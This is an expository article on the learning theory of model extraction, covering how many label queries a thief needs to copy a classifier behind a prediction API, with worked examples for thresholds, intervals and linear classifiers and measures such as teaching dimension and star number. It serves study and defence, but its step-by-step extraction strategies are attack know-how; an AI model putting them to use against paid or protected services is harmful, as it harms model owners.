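# Learning theory and the number of label queries needed to steal a classifier

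## What does it mean to steal a classifier from its labels alone?

Model extraction, or model stealing, is the reconstruction of a machine-learning model by someone who can send it inputs and read its outputs but cannot look inside it. The target is usually a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam for a message, or one of the ten digits for a scanned numeral. Companies train classifiers on data that cost money to collect, and some sell the predictions one at a time over the internet. A buyer who chooses the inputs well can try to work out the rule behind the answers, and with a good enough copy no longer needs the seller. Since the 1980s, learning theorists have studied how many answers this takes, treating the thief as a student and the victim as a teacher.

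Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, reported that Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction and Google at least $0.50 per 1,000. A thief might want to avoid such fees, learn something about the private data behind the model, or find out how to get past a spam or malware filter. In each case the main cost is the queries, and their number determines whether the theft is worthwhile. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, calculated the break-even price per query for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs that would cost about $2,400 to label by hand. A thief who needs 20 million queries saves money only if each costs less than $0.00012, while one who needs 3,000 can pay up to $0.80 each. The 20 million queries would cost $2,000 at Amazon's 2016 price, a saving of about $400, and $10,000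 at Google's minimum.

The attackers in that comparison saw more than labels. Many services return the model's probability for the predicted class along with the class itself, which lets an attacker steal some models with very few queries. Logistic regression, for example, computes a weighted sum w·x + β of the d numbers in the input x and turns it into a probability by the formula 1/(1 + e^−(w·x+β)). Inverting the formula turns each answer into a linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and β, so d + 1 queries are enough to solve for all of them. The obvious countermeasure is to return only the predicted class, called a hard label. With two classes, a hard label carries "one bit of information" (Angluin, 1988, *Queries and Concept Learning*).

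Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that stealing a classifier from a service that returns only hard labels is a problem learning theorists already knew well. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) gave the learner of an unknown yes-or-no rule two routines. EXAMPLES returns a random input for which the rule holds, and ORACLE reports whether the rule holds for any input the learner chooses. Angluin studied ORACLE-style requests as membership queries, so named because the learner asks whether an element belongs to an unknown set, and compared them with five other types of query. Few people had tried the resulting algorithms on real models before 2016. According to *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026), the number of queries needed for complete extraction is still unknown for many classes of model.

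### A threshold on a line

A simple classifier takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x > θ and 0 otherwise, where θ is secret. For example, a lender might reject every applicant whose risk score is above an undisclosed limit. This classifier is the target, the hidden function that answers the queries. The hypothesis class is the set of functions that the target is assumed to belong to, which here contains one threshold function for every possible θ. Labels rule out some of these functions, and the ones that agree with every label seen so far make up the version space. If 0.2 gets the label 0 and 0.7 gets the label 1, then θ is at least 0.2 and less than 0.7, and the version space contains the threshold functions with θ in that range.

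The error ε is how much disagreement between copy and target the thief will accept. When inputs are spread evenly over [0,1], a copy with its threshold at θ̂ is wrong exactly between θ̂ and θ, so its error equals the distance between the two thresholds. Let this error be 0.001.

Suppose first that the thief can't choose the inputs and only receives random ones with their labels. The thief can set the copy's threshold at the smallest input labeled 1. The copy's error then exceeds 0.001 only if no input fell in the stretch of length 0.001 just to the right of θ. A single input misses that stretch with probability 0.999, so n inputs all miss it with probability 0.999^n, which is roughly e^(−0.001n). With 1,000 labels, the copy's error is at most 0.001 about 63% of the time. To be 95% sure of that accuracy, the thief needs 2,995 labels. In general, the number of labels needed grows as 1/ε, because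 almost every random input lands far from θ, where the thief can already infer the label from earlier ones.

A thief who can choose the inputs first queries 0.5, and the label shows which half contains θ. The next query is the midpoint of that half, and so on. Each label halves the version space, so after q queries it has length 2^(−q). Ten queries shrink it to 1/1024, below 0.001, so any threshold inside it is accurate enough. (Nine suffice if the thief outputs the midpoint.) In general, the thief needs log2(1/ε) queries, rounded up, and is certain to succeed, whereas random inputs leave a 5% chance of failure. For ε = 0.000001, the thief needs 20 labels, compared with about three million if the inputs are random.

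Pool-based learning falls between these two. The learner may request labels only for inputs that come from the natural distribution. The thief collects 2,995 unlabelled inputs, sorts them and runs the binary search over the sorted list. The labels can switch from 0 to 1 in 2,996 places, so the thief needs 12 labels to find the right one and can infer the other 2,983. *Activized Learning* (2011) contains the general form of this method, in which log2(m) + 1 label requests replace m labelled examples.

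A learner that must choose its queries from a pool needs hardly more labels to learn a threshold than one that can query any input. This is specific to one dimension. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) reports that, for a straight boundary in two dimensions, a pool-based learner can again need on the order of 1/ε labels, while a learner that can query any input still needs only a number proportional to log(1/ε).

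The number of random labels also depends on how rich the hypothesis class is, usually measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because a single point can get either label, but with two points, the left one can never get 1 while the right one gets 0. Functions that output 1 inside an interval and 0 outside it have VC dimension 2, since they can produce all four labellings of two points but cannot give three points the labels 1, 0, 1. For random examples, the label count grows in proportion to the VC dimension and polynomially in 1/ε, a result that *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) treats as well understood. For membership queries over infinite classes, no one has found a single quantity that predicts the label count in the same way, and Wang and Dughmi offer only a conjecture.

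The counts in this example are instances of query complexity, the smallest number of labels with which some learner can reach error ε with probability at least 1 − δ for every target in the class. Here δ is the allowed probability of failure.

### Theft as an experiment

Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, define the theft as an experiment with two parties. A server holds a target f* from a hypothesis class F. The thief knows F but not which member the server holds. The experiment starts with a fixed function Err that measures how far a copy is from the target, a fixed tolerance ε and a budget of q queries. In each round the thief sends an input x, which it may choose using all earlier answers, and receives f*(x). After at most q queries the thief outputs a function f̂. The experiment returns 1 if Err(f̂)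 ≤ ε and 0 otherwise.

A thief carries out an ε-extraction attack of complexity q and confidence γ against F if, for every f* in F, the experiment returns 1 with probability at least γ over the thief's own random choices. Binary search is a 0.001-extraction attack of complexity 10 and confidence 1 against the class of thresholds when Err is the distance between θ̂ and θ.

Their Observation 1 links this to learning theory. Suppose some learner for F, using membership queries, reaches error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ after q(ε, δ) queries. Then there is an ε-extraction attack against F with the same complexity q(ε, δ) and confidence 1 − δ. To prove this, let the thief run the learner. The server answers each query just as the learner's oracle would, so the probability that the experiment returns 1 is the probability that the learner's output has error at most ε, which is at least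 1 − δ by hypothesis. The argument requires a learner that needs only the answers to its queries. A pool-based learner also needs unlabelled inputs from the natural distribution, which a thief may not have, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues modelled theft with membership queries.

The converse also holds, though the observation does not include it. A thief who succeeds with probability γ against every target in F is, by definition, a membership-query learner for F with δ = 1 − γ. Any lower bound on the number of queries such a learner needs therefore applies to the thief too.

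Such a lower bound is on the number of queries a thief needs to succeed for every f* in F. Any thief with a smaller budget fails too often on some member of F, but may still succeed on a given one. For example, a thief who makes no queries and always outputs θ̂ = 0.5 steals the threshold at 0.5 perfectly. This does not contradict the ten-query figure above, because the same thief fails on nearly every other threshold. Worst-case theory therefore tells the owner of a particular model little about how hard that model is to steal.

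Upper bounds on the number of queries rest on assumptions, any of which may be false in practice. One is that the thief knows a hypothesis class containing the target. Suppose the thief assumes a threshold θ, but the lender answers 1 only for scores between 0.3 and 0.4. Using binary search, the thief asks about 0.5, gets 0, asks about 0.75, gets 0 again, and after ten zeros concludes that θ is within 0.001 of 1. Every answer is consistent with a threshold, yet the copy answers 0 almost everywhere and is wrong on a tenth of all inputs, a hundred times the promised error. For a thief who does not know the class, Tramèr and colleagues proposed trying the attack for each plausible class, measuring each copy's disagreement with the target on a set of test inputs, and keeping a copy that does well. The thief can reuse the same test answers for every candidate, which limits the extra queries. This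 works only if one of the candidate classes contains a rule close to the target.

The thief may also send any input. Angluin noted that this is a problem with human teachers, because a program that wants a doctor's opinion on a particular kind of tumour would first have to make a convincing X-ray of one. An automated service will label even a meaningless input. But some services compute the classifier's features from a raw input, so the thief cannot always set those features to any value. The setting also assumes that the answers are true. If θ is 0.3 and the server gives a false label only on the first query, binary search moves into the wrong half and ends up near 0.5, even though every later answer is true. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested their attacks on linear classifiers, on servers that falsify some answers and on non-linear models, and found that false answers considerably increased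 the number of queries needed.

### What counts as a copy

The experiment leaves the function Err unspecified because thieves have different goals, and the number of label queries needed depends heavily on the goal. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) ranked the possible goals by strictness in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*.

The most demanding aim, which they call "purely a strawman", is a copy with the same parameters. In a ReLU network, a neural network whose units output max(0, z), one can multiply a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing any output. One can also reorder the units in a layer. An attacker cannot tell such networks apart with any number of queries. Even for the threshold, hard labels do not determine the parameters, because testing whether x − 0.3 is positive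 gives the same label on every input as testing whether 10x − 3 is positive.

A thief can instead aim for a copy that gives the same label as the original on every input, which Jagielski and colleagues call functional equivalence. For the threshold, this means θ̂ = θ. If θ can be any real number, no finite number of queries guarantees this, because an interval of possible values always remains. If the input can take only 256 values, like the brightness of a pixel, a threshold can label them in 257 ways, and nine queries are enough to find the right one.

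The third aim is fidelity, the probability that copy and target give the same label to an input drawn from the natural distribution. It is often much easier to reach. Suppose θ is 0.3 and no applicant ever has a score between 0.25 and 0.45. If the thief knows about this gap, two queries, at 0.25 and 0.45, give a copy that agrees with the target on every applicant. A thief who does not know where the natural inputs lie can end up with a copy whose threshold is close to the target's but whose fidelity is low. If all scores fall between 0.3000 and 0.3005, a copy with its threshold at 0.3008 is within 0.001 of the target and mislabels nearly every applicant. Wang and Dughmi make the general point that if the learner has no access to the distribution, an adversary can place all the inputs that matter where the learner never queried. The 12-label search over a pool avoids this problem because it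 measures error by the share of natural inputs mislabeled, not by the distance between thresholds.

Tramèr and colleagues measured how often a copy disagreed with its target, both on test data and on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space. On logistic regression models with more than two classes, all three of their label-only strategies produced copies that disagreed less often on the test data. They suspected that test points on average lie far from the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the predicted label changes, so a copy with a slightly misplaced boundary still labels them as the target does.

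None of these aims requires the target's labels to be correct. Task accuracy, the share of inputs the copy labels correctly, is a separate measure. If the lender's limit is 0.30 but the limit that best separates good risks from bad is 0.32, a copy at 0.32 is more accurate than the original and disagrees with it on 2% of evenly spread inputs. That copy would suit someone who wants a free substitute for the service, but not someone who wants to predict the lender's decisions.

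### Queries and computing time

Query complexity counts labels and nothing else. The learner may think for as long as it likes between one query and the next, and for many classes this allowance makes all the difference. Angluin describes a strategy for any finite class of N hypotheses that shows how large the gap can be. It uses equivalence queries, in which the learner proposes a complete hypothesis and receives either a yes or an input on which the hypothesis is wrong. The learner keeps a list of all hypotheses that are still possible and proposes their majority vote. Each counterexample shows that the majority was wrong somewhere and so removes at least half of the list, and log2(N) proposals are enough. For a small neural network with 1,000 weights of one byte each, that is 8,000 proposals at most, but the list would start with 2^8000 entries. (Prediction services do not answer equivalence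 queries, so the strategy is not an attack as it stands.)

For this reason, Valiant counted a class as learnable only if the learner finishes in polynomial time, and he used an argument from cryptography to show that some simple functions are not learnable in this sense. If a cipher with a secret key withstands chosen-plaintext attack, nobody can feasibly work out the encryption function, or even approximate it, after seeing its output on many inputs of their choice. Such a function is easy to compute but infeasible to learn. Its query complexity can still be tiny. A 128-bit key gives 2^128 candidate functions, and if each one-bit answer eliminates about half of the remaining keys, about 140 answers leave only the true one. The answers then determine the function completely, but the thief still has no practical way to find it.

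Checking a finished copy can be just as hard. Jagielski and colleagues proved that deciding whether two neural networks compute the same function is NP-hard even with the weights of both, so no known method is fast in every case.

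## How few label queries could suffice, and which classes reach that minimum?

Even with unlimited computing time, a learner that can identify every function in a finite class C needs at least log2|C| queries when there are two possible labels, where |C| is the number of functions in C. For a million functions, that is 20 queries. The bound follows from counting the sequences of labels that a deterministic learner, whose next query depends only on the labels it has already received, could see. After q queries, there are at most 2^q such sequences, and each leads to one output. If C contains more than 2^q functions, at least two of them produce the same sequence, so the learner outputs the same copy for both, and that copy is wrong for at least one.

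Letting the learner make random choices barely lowers the minimum number of queries. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017) gives a minimum of log2|C| − 1 for a randomized learner that only has to succeed with probability 3/4. If the target is drawn uniformly at random from C, then for any fixed set of the learner's random choices, q answers lead to at most 2^q different outputs, so the learner is right with probability at most 2^q/|C|. This reaches 3/4 only when q is at least about log2|C| − 0.4.

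The count also works when the thief tolerates an error ε, provided it includes only functions that all disagree with each other on more than 2ε of the inputs, because no copy can be within ε of two such functions. For thresholds on inputs spread evenly over [0,1] and ε = 0.001, 500 thresholds fit at distances greater than 0.002. Eight labels can distinguish at most 256 functions, so the thief needs at least nine. Binary search reaches this minimum if the thief outputs the midpoint of the remaining interval.

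With k classes, q queries can produce at most k^q sequences of answers, so the minimum falls to log2|C|/log2 k. A label from a ten-class digit reader carries at most 3.3 bits and one from a 1,000-class image classifier at most 10, so going from two classes to 1,000 reduces the minimum by at most a factor of ten. The minimum depends on the number of different functions, not the number of parameter settings. The same counting argument gives lower bounds for linear classifiers and neural networks if we know how many functions they can compute.

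### Halving the version space

To meet the bound, a learner must find, for each query, an input that half of the remaining functions label 1 and half label 0. Either answer then halves the version space, so log2|C| queries leave one function. For thresholds, the midpoint of the remaining range is always such an input. For other classes, even the best available input may split the version space unevenly, and the worst case is then the answer that leaves more functions.

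The learner could also plan several queries ahead. The minimum number of queries is one plus the minimum for the functions that remain after the learner picks the best input and the server gives the worse answer. In principle, this recursion yields the best strategy for any finite class. Bshouty reports that computing the optimum is NP-complete, even when the problem's size is measured by the number of functions and inputs. A greedy learner, which always picks the input with the most even split, needs at most about ln|C| times the optimal number of queries. If the optimum is T queries, some input must split off roughly |C|/T functions or more whichever label comes back, since otherwise a server that always gave the majority's answer would leave several functions after T queries. Each greedy query therefore removes at least about a fraction 1/T of the version space, and T·ln|C| of them reduce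 it to one function. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a substantially better factor.

A computer can get reasonably close to the optimal number of queries, at least when the class is small enough to list, but that number can be far larger than log2|C|.

### One positive point among n

Suppose there are n possible inputs and the target classifier labels exactly one of them 1. The class has n functions, one for each possible positive input, so log2 n bits are enough to identify the target. A thief who queries any other input gets the label 0 and rules out only that input.

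Angluin described a server that makes the thief's task as hard as possible by not fixing the target in advance. It answers 0 to every query while at least two positions remain, and these answers are always consistent with some target because any position not yet queried could be the positive one. Each query removes at most one position, so the thief needs n − 1 queries to narrow n positions to one. With a million inputs, that is 999,999 queries to obtain 20 bits.

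This holds even if the server is not malicious. If the positive point is in a random place, a thief who makes q queries and then guesses is right with probability (q + 1)/n, so a 95% chance of success still takes about 950,000 queries. The thief needs so many because each label gives very little information. A label gives a full bit only when both answers are equally likely, but here the first label is 0 with probability 0.999999 and gives about 0.00002 bits on average.

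Angluin generalized the example. Suppose that for every pair of functions in a set of N, the inputs that both functions label 1 are the same (there may be none). Then N − 1 queries are necessary, because the server can answer 1 on those shared inputs and 0 elsewhere, so that each answer excludes at most one function. For example, a fraud filter might look at 20 yes-or-no fields and flag one exact combination of them. There are 2^20 combinations, so the rule takes 20 bits to write down and up to 1,048,575 queries to find. A filter that passes one combination and flags all others is just as hard to find, by the same argument with the labels swapped.

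Whether a thief can reach the counting bound depends on which inputs the server will label as much as on the functions in the class. In 1943 Robert Dorfman proposed a cheaper way to test American recruits for syphilis, which Bshouty treats as a problem of learning from membership queries. A laboratory can mix blood from several men and test the mixture, which is positive if any of them is infected. If exactly one man in 1,000 is infected, the laboratory tests the mixed blood of 500 to learn which half contains him, then keeps halving the group and finds him in ten tests. There are still 1,000 candidates, but the inputs are now groups of men, some of which split the candidates in half. With at most d infected men among n, the number of tests grows in proportion to d·log n.

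A thief may also not need to find the exact position of the positive input. If a million inputs are equally common and only one is positive, a copy that always outputs 0 is wrong on one in a million inputs and takes no queries to build. Finding the positive inputs matters, and can take many queries, when the natural inputs concentrate on a few such points, or when the positive region is large enough that missing it causes significant error but small enough to be hard to find.

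### Thresholds and intervals

A small change to the lender's rule gives a class of the second kind. Suppose the classifier outputs 1 for scores between a and b and 0 otherwise, where a and b are secret and the scores are evenly spread over [0,1]. The permitted error is again 0.001.

We can divide [0,1] into 999 equal segments and place inside each an interval slightly wider than 0.001. A query falls into at most one of these intervals. If the server answers 0 every time, at least two intervals remain possible after 997 queries. Their classifiers differ on more than 0.002 of the inputs, so no copy can be within 0.001 of both, and the thief needs at least 998 queries.

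The thief can query 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.999, and these 999 queries are enough. If every label is 0, the hidden interval is narrower than 0.001, and a copy that always outputs 0 is accurate enough. Otherwise, each end of the interval lies in a known gap of length 0.001. The thief puts the copy's endpoint in the middle of each gap, so the error is at most 0.0005 at each end.

Intervals take about 1,000 queries where thresholds take nine. Halving ε adds one query for thresholds but doubles the number for intervals. Wang and Dughmi use the two classes as their basic contrast because no strategy achieves a logarithmic rate for intervals, with a pool or with arbitrary queries. This difference can't be predicted from the VC dimensions, which are 1 for thresholds and 2 for intervals.

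Nearly all of the queries go towards finding one input labelled 1. A thief who already has such an input, at position p, can run one binary search between 0 and p and another between p and 1. Nine queries in each direction leave a total error of at most p/1024 + (1 − p)/1024, which is below 0.001, so 18 labels replace a thousand. A single call to Valiant's EXAMPLES routine would supply the starting point. In practice, an applicant whom the lender is known to have rejected would work equally well. A guarantee that the hidden interval is at least 0.1 wide has a similar effect, because one of the nine scores 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 must then lie in it, and the thief needs at most 27 queries in all.

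### Measuring how hard a class is to certify

Researchers have proposed many quantities that might predict the number of queries for any class, without a separate argument for each one. *Queries Revisited* (Angluin, 2001) surveys eight. Of these, the extended teaching dimension works best for membership queries on finite classes. According to *A Survey of Quantum Learning Theory* (2017), Moshkov introduced it in 1983, and Hegedűs named it in 1995.

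The plain teaching dimension is the fewest labelled inputs that a teacher who knows the target needs to identify it to a student. It is 1 for the class of functions that label exactly one of n inputs positive, because only one function in the class fits once the teacher shows the positive input. A learner without a teacher needs n − 1 queries for the same class.

The extended version repairs this by considering every labelling h of the inputs, including labellings that no function in the class produces. A specifying set for h is a set of inputs on which at most one function in C agrees with h. The extended teaching dimension, ETD, is the size of the smallest specifying set for the worst h. In the single-point class, let h be the labelling that is 0 everywhere. For any set of m inputs, n − m functions agree with h on all of them, so the smallest specifying set has n − 1 inputs. For thresholds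 on a finite row of points, ETD is 2. If h has a 1 to the left of a 0, no threshold agrees with h on those two points. Otherwise, h is itself a threshold, and the two points on either side of its jump identify it.

ETD is a lower bound on the number of queries. If the server answers according to the worst h, then after fewer than ETD queries at least two functions in C still agree with all the answers, and the learner cannot tell which is the target.

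It also gives an upper bound, by adapting Angluin's majority-vote strategy to membership queries. The learner takes the majority vote h of the remaining candidates and queries a specifying set for h, which needs at most ETD labels. If every answer agrees with h, at most one candidate is left. If an answer disagrees, it rules out at least half the candidates, so ETD·log2|C| queries identify the target. Balcázar, Castro and Guijarro, in *A New Abstract Combinatorial Dimension for Exact Learning via Queries*, sharpened the argument slightly. Some input in the specifying set removes a good share of the candidates even when its label agrees with the majority, so the learner can query only that input and then repeat with the remaining candidates. This lowers the bound to ETD times ln|C|, rounded up.

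Bshouty improves the ETD·log2|C| bound to one of order (ETD/log ETD)·log|C|. The learner queries any input whose label is sure to remove a fraction of roughly (log ETD)/ETD of the version space. It queries a specifying set only when there is no such input, because the majority on every input is then so large that a single answer against it removes nearly all of the version space. Moshkov constructed classes that require this many queries, up to a constant factor, so no general bound in terms of ETD and |C| alone can be much better. For the single positive point, Bshouty's formula gives about n, close to the true n − 1, while ETD·log2|C| is too large by a factor of log2 n.

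The lower bounds ETD and log2|C|, together with the upper bound built from both, imply that a finite class can be learned exactly with few queries if and only if both quantities are small. Hellerstein, Pillaipakkamnatt and colleagues (1996), in *How many queries are needed to learn?*, studied a related condition for learners that may also make equivalence queries. According to Balcázar and colleagues, Hellerstein's group also proved that the plain teaching dimension suffices for membership queries if the class is projection-closed, meaning that fixing an input variable to a constant always gives another function in the class. For example, if one of the fraud filter's 20 fields is fixed to a value that does not match, the filter never flags anything. A projection-closed class would therefore have to include the function that always outputs 0. Even a teacher would need all 2^20 inputs to prove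 that a filter never flags anything, so the plain teaching dimension would reflect the difficulty of learning the class. Hegedűs removed the need for projection closure by using the extended teaching dimension.

For thresholds on [0,1] none of this says anything about the number of labels, because the class is infinite and so is log2|C|.

### The star number

For pool-based learning, Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, determined which infinite classes have a logarithmic rate when labels are noiseless and the input distribution is arbitrary. They used the star number, which is the largest s for which there are inputs x1, …, xs and functions h0, h1, …, hs in the class such that each of h1, …, hs disagrees with h0 on the input with the same index and on none of the other chosen inputs. If there is no largest s, the star number is infinite.

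A star is the single-positive-point problem inside a larger class. If h0 labels all s inputs negative, h1 labels only x1 positive, h2 only x2, and so on. If the natural inputs are spread over these s points and the thief may query only those points, the thief has to check them one at a time.

Thresholds have star number 2, because moving the threshold can flip one point on each side of the jump separately. With a third point, two would be on the same side, and moving the threshold past the farther one would also flip the nearer. Intervals have an infinite star number, because however many points there are, a short enough interval can contain any one of them and miss the rest. For intervals in [0,1] of width at least w, Hanneke and Yang calculated that the star number is between ⌊2/w⌋ and ⌊2/w⌋ + 2, so it is between 20 and 22 when w = 0.1.

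Up to constant factors, the number of labels a pool-based learner needs in the worst case is at least the largest of min(s, 1/ε), d and log min(1/ε, N), where s is the star number, d is the VC dimension and N is the number of functions in the class. It is at most log(1/ε) times the smallest of s, d/ε and s·d/log s. For a fixed infinite class, the count therefore grows as log(1/ε) if s is finite and at least as fast as 1/ε if s is infinite. Hanneke and Yang also showed that almost every measure previously proposed for pool-based learning, including a version of the extended teaching dimension, equals the star number in the worst case over all distributions.

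Most interesting classes do not reach this minimum. Linear classifiers with two or more inputs have an infinite star number. If n points lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, however large n is. A thief who may query only those n points therefore faces the single-positive-point problem again.

### Queries outside the pool

The star number no longer reliably predicts how many queries are needed once the thief can query any point. The thief can draw a square around the circle and query its four corners. If all four had the same label, everything inside the square would have it too, because a straight line cannot separate a point from four corners surrounding it. So if the line crosses the square, some corner has the rarer label. The line crosses the two edges whose end corners have different labels, and a binary search along each finds the crossings, which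 fix the line. The corners supply an example of the rarer label, as a known rejected applicant did for the interval, and the number of queries for evenly spread inputs grows only as log(1/ε). Wang and Dughmi extend the logarithmic rate in the plane to arbitrary distributions with a proof that also starts from the corners. Intervals also have an infinite star number, but querying any point doesn't help there, because no point outside a line segment reveals where the gap is.

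The synthesized teaching dimension adapts the measure to learners that can query any input in the space. For a finite set S of m inputs whose labels the learner must determine, it is the smallest number of queries that leaves at most one possible labelling of S, in the worst case over S and the labelling h. It correctly separates familiar classes that need few queries from those that need many. Wang and Dughmi prove that it stays below d·2^d for linear classifiers on d-dimensional inputs, however large m is, and that it is at least m − 1 for intervals.

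It fails on a class they built for the purpose. Each function in the class, numbered N = 1, 2, 3, …, assigns label 1 to the points of the unit square that lie on or below a boundary. The boundary is flat at height 1/4 − 1/(8N), apart from one triangular bump that rises by 1/2. The functions are grouped into blocks, with k·2^k consecutive numbers in block k. Each block k has k bump positions of its own, and its functions cycle through them in order, starting with position 1.

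A teacher who knows N needs two queries at the left edge of the square, one just below the boundary and one just above. These determine the flat height, which determines N and therefore the position of the bump, so the synthesized teaching dimension is at most 2. If the natural inputs are the k bump peaks of block k, with equal weight, then exactly one of them is positive, and a learner must find it to make a copy with error below 1/k. The learner could test the peaks one by one, which takes up to k − 1 queries. It could also find N by binary search on the height, but with k·2^k candidates that takes more than k queries. Because the positions rotate, the early steps of the search reveal almost nothing about the bump. Its position depends on the last few binary digits of the height, which the learner cannot query separately.

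Combining the two approaches does not help either. Wang and Dughmi prove that t questions, each about either the height or one bump, identify the right peak with probability at most (t + 1)/k, plus a term that is negligible while t is well below k. Each label query amounts to at most two such questions. For k = 1,000, a thief therefore needs at least 250 queries for a 50% chance of an error below 0.001, whereas a logarithmic rate would require about ten. The number of queries grows as 1/ε even though every target has a two-label proof.

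The older theory of finite classes is consistent with this. Block 1,000 alone contains 1,000·2^1000 functions and has an extended teaching dimension of at most 2, so the majority-vote bound is about 2,020 queries. The synthesized teaching dimension fails only because it omits the factor log|C|, which in this class is far larger than the logarithm of the number of inputs that matter.

Wang and Dughmi therefore went back to halving. They start from the number of queries a single adaptive strategy needs to determine the labels of any m inputs for every target in the class. They prove that if this number grows as log m and the VC dimension is finite, the label count grows as log(1/ε). The learner draws about (1/ε)·log(1/ε) random inputs, enough that two functions which agree on all of them differ on at most ε of the distribution, and then determines their labels. The result is little help in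 judging a new class, though, because someone must first find the strategy.

The proposed test is the synthesized halving dimension, the smallest t such that, for any m inputs and any version space, some list of t queries chosen in advance leaves at most half (rounded up) of the possible labellings of those inputs, whatever the answers. For thresholds, one query is enough. For intervals, t is at least about m/2, because a version space may consist of intervals that each surround just one of the m inputs, and each query answered 0 removes only one of them.

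If the halving dimension stays below a constant as m grows, repeated halving provably determines m labels in a number of queries proportional to log m. Wang and Dughmi conjecture the converse, that the halving dimension is bounded by a constant whenever some strategy determines m labels in a number of queries proportional to log m.

The proof of the converse covers only almost perfect strategies, which never take more than log2 m + B queries to find m labels, for a fixed B. The halving dimension is then at most 2^(B+2) − 1. The strategy can be drawn as a tree that branches on each answer. Asking every query in the top B + 2 levels at once, whether or not the strategy would have reached it, takes at most 2^(B+2) − 1 queries, or seven for B = 1. The part of the tree below is then too shallow to separate more than half of the labellings. But if the strategy takes 2·log2 m queries, which is still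 a logarithmic rate, the same argument produces a list of about 2m queries, more than the learner would need to ask for all m labels directly.

Finite classes show how the converse could fail. Wang and Dughmi describe one with n trees, each with 2^n leaves, in which the target labels a single leaf of a single tree positive. Queries on one set of extra inputs reveal whether a given tree is the right one, and queries on another reveal the binary digits of the leaf's number within the right tree. For n = 20 there are about 21 million functions. The thief asks about the trees one at a time, which takes at most 19 queries, and then reads off 20 digits, for a total of at most 39. But a negative answer about a tree rules out only that tree's functions, so halving the version space takes about n/2 queries. This number grows with n, while the total remains within a factor of two of the counting bound.

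A single infinite class with the same behaviour would refute the conjecture. Combining these finite classes into one does not work, because the natural inputs can then include one leaf from each of m different classes, and a query about one leaf reveals nothing about the others. Wang and Dughmi also leave open whether choosing queries at random could achieve a logarithmic rate for a class where no deterministic strategy does.

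## How many label queries does a linear classifier need?

A linear classifier, or halfspace, with two or more input features has an infinite star number, so a thief who may query only natural inputs can need on the order of 1/ε labels. A thief who may query any point needs about d·log2(1/ε) labels for d features, or roughly one label per binary digit of each weight. Theorists have given an explicit algorithm for this class and a lower bound close to the number of queries it uses, and other researchers have counted the queries in a working attack.

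The classifier multiplies each coordinate of an input by a weight, adds up the products and outputs 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The points where the sum is zero form the decision boundary, a hyperplane through the origin. (Classifiers whose boundary misses the origin come later.) Multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes no label, so the thief can assume that the weight vector w has length 1 and is therefore a point on the unit sphere in d dimensions. The error ε is, for now, the straight-line distance between w and the copy's weight vector. If the inputs point evenly in all directions, the copy and target disagree on a fraction of them equal to the angle between the two vectors divided by 180°. A distance of 0.0001 then means about one disagreement in 31,000 inputs.

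### One plane at a time

With two inputs, w is a point on a circle. A query x gets the label 1 exactly when w lies within 90° of x, so the first label narrows w to half of the circle. The thief then chooses each query to halve the remaining arc. After q labels the arc covers 360°/2^q, and its midpoint is at most 180°/2^q from w. Copying w to within ε radians therefore takes log2(π/ε) labels, rounded up.

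Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, in *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting*, reduce the task of stealing a classifier with any number of inputs to a series of these searches. If the thief sets every input except the first two to zero, the label depends only on the first two weights, and a search in that plane finds their direction. The thief then treats this direction as a single coordinate, pairs it with the third input, and searches that plane. Each search merges two coordinates into one, so d − 1 searches are enough.

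Suppose the hidden weights are 2, 3 and 6, which scale to 2/7, 3/7 and 6/7 at length 1. In the plane of the first two inputs, their direction is 56.31° from the first axis. The queries (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both get the label 1, so both weights are positive and the angle is between 0° and 90°. The query (−1, 1, 0) also gets the label 1, so the second weight is larger than the first and the angle is above 45°. The query (−0.924, 0.383, 0) gets the label 0, so the angle is below 67.5°. Six more labels narrow the range to 56.25° to 56.60°, and the midpoint gives the direction (0.553, 0.833, 0).

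The second search uses the plane that contains this direction and the third axis. There the target lies at 59.00°, and ten labels place it between 58.71° and 59.06°. The midpoint gives the copy (0.286, 0.431, 0.856), which corresponds to weights of 2.000, 3.014 and 5.993 on the original scale. After 20 labels the copy is at a distance of 0.0022 from the target. (Nineteen would do, because the thief already knows the first label of the second search.)

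The first search was slightly off, so the second took place in a slightly tilted plane, and with many inputs such errors can add up. Chen and colleagues prove that if every search is accurate to within ε, the final copy is within 5ε(d − 1) of the target, in whatever order the thief merges the coordinates. In the example, the bound is 0.031, 14 times the actual error. To guarantee a final error of at most ε, the thief runs each search to an accuracy of ε/(5(d − 1)) and needs (d − 1)·log2(5π(d − 1)/ε) labels, with the logarithm rounded up. The count is of order d·log(1/ε), plus a term of order d·log d that accounts for the accumulated errors. For d = 64 and ε = 0.0001, the thief needs 63 searches of 24 labels each, or 1,512 labels. Computing time is negligible, since the thief only has to keep track of the two ends of the current arc.

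### The smallest possible count

The counting argument for finite classes also works on the sphere if we compare areas instead of counting functions. With q labels, a thief can produce at most 2^q different copies, and each copy is good enough only for targets within distance ε of it, which form a round cap on the sphere. If the caps around all 2^q copies do not cover the sphere, the thief fails on some target.

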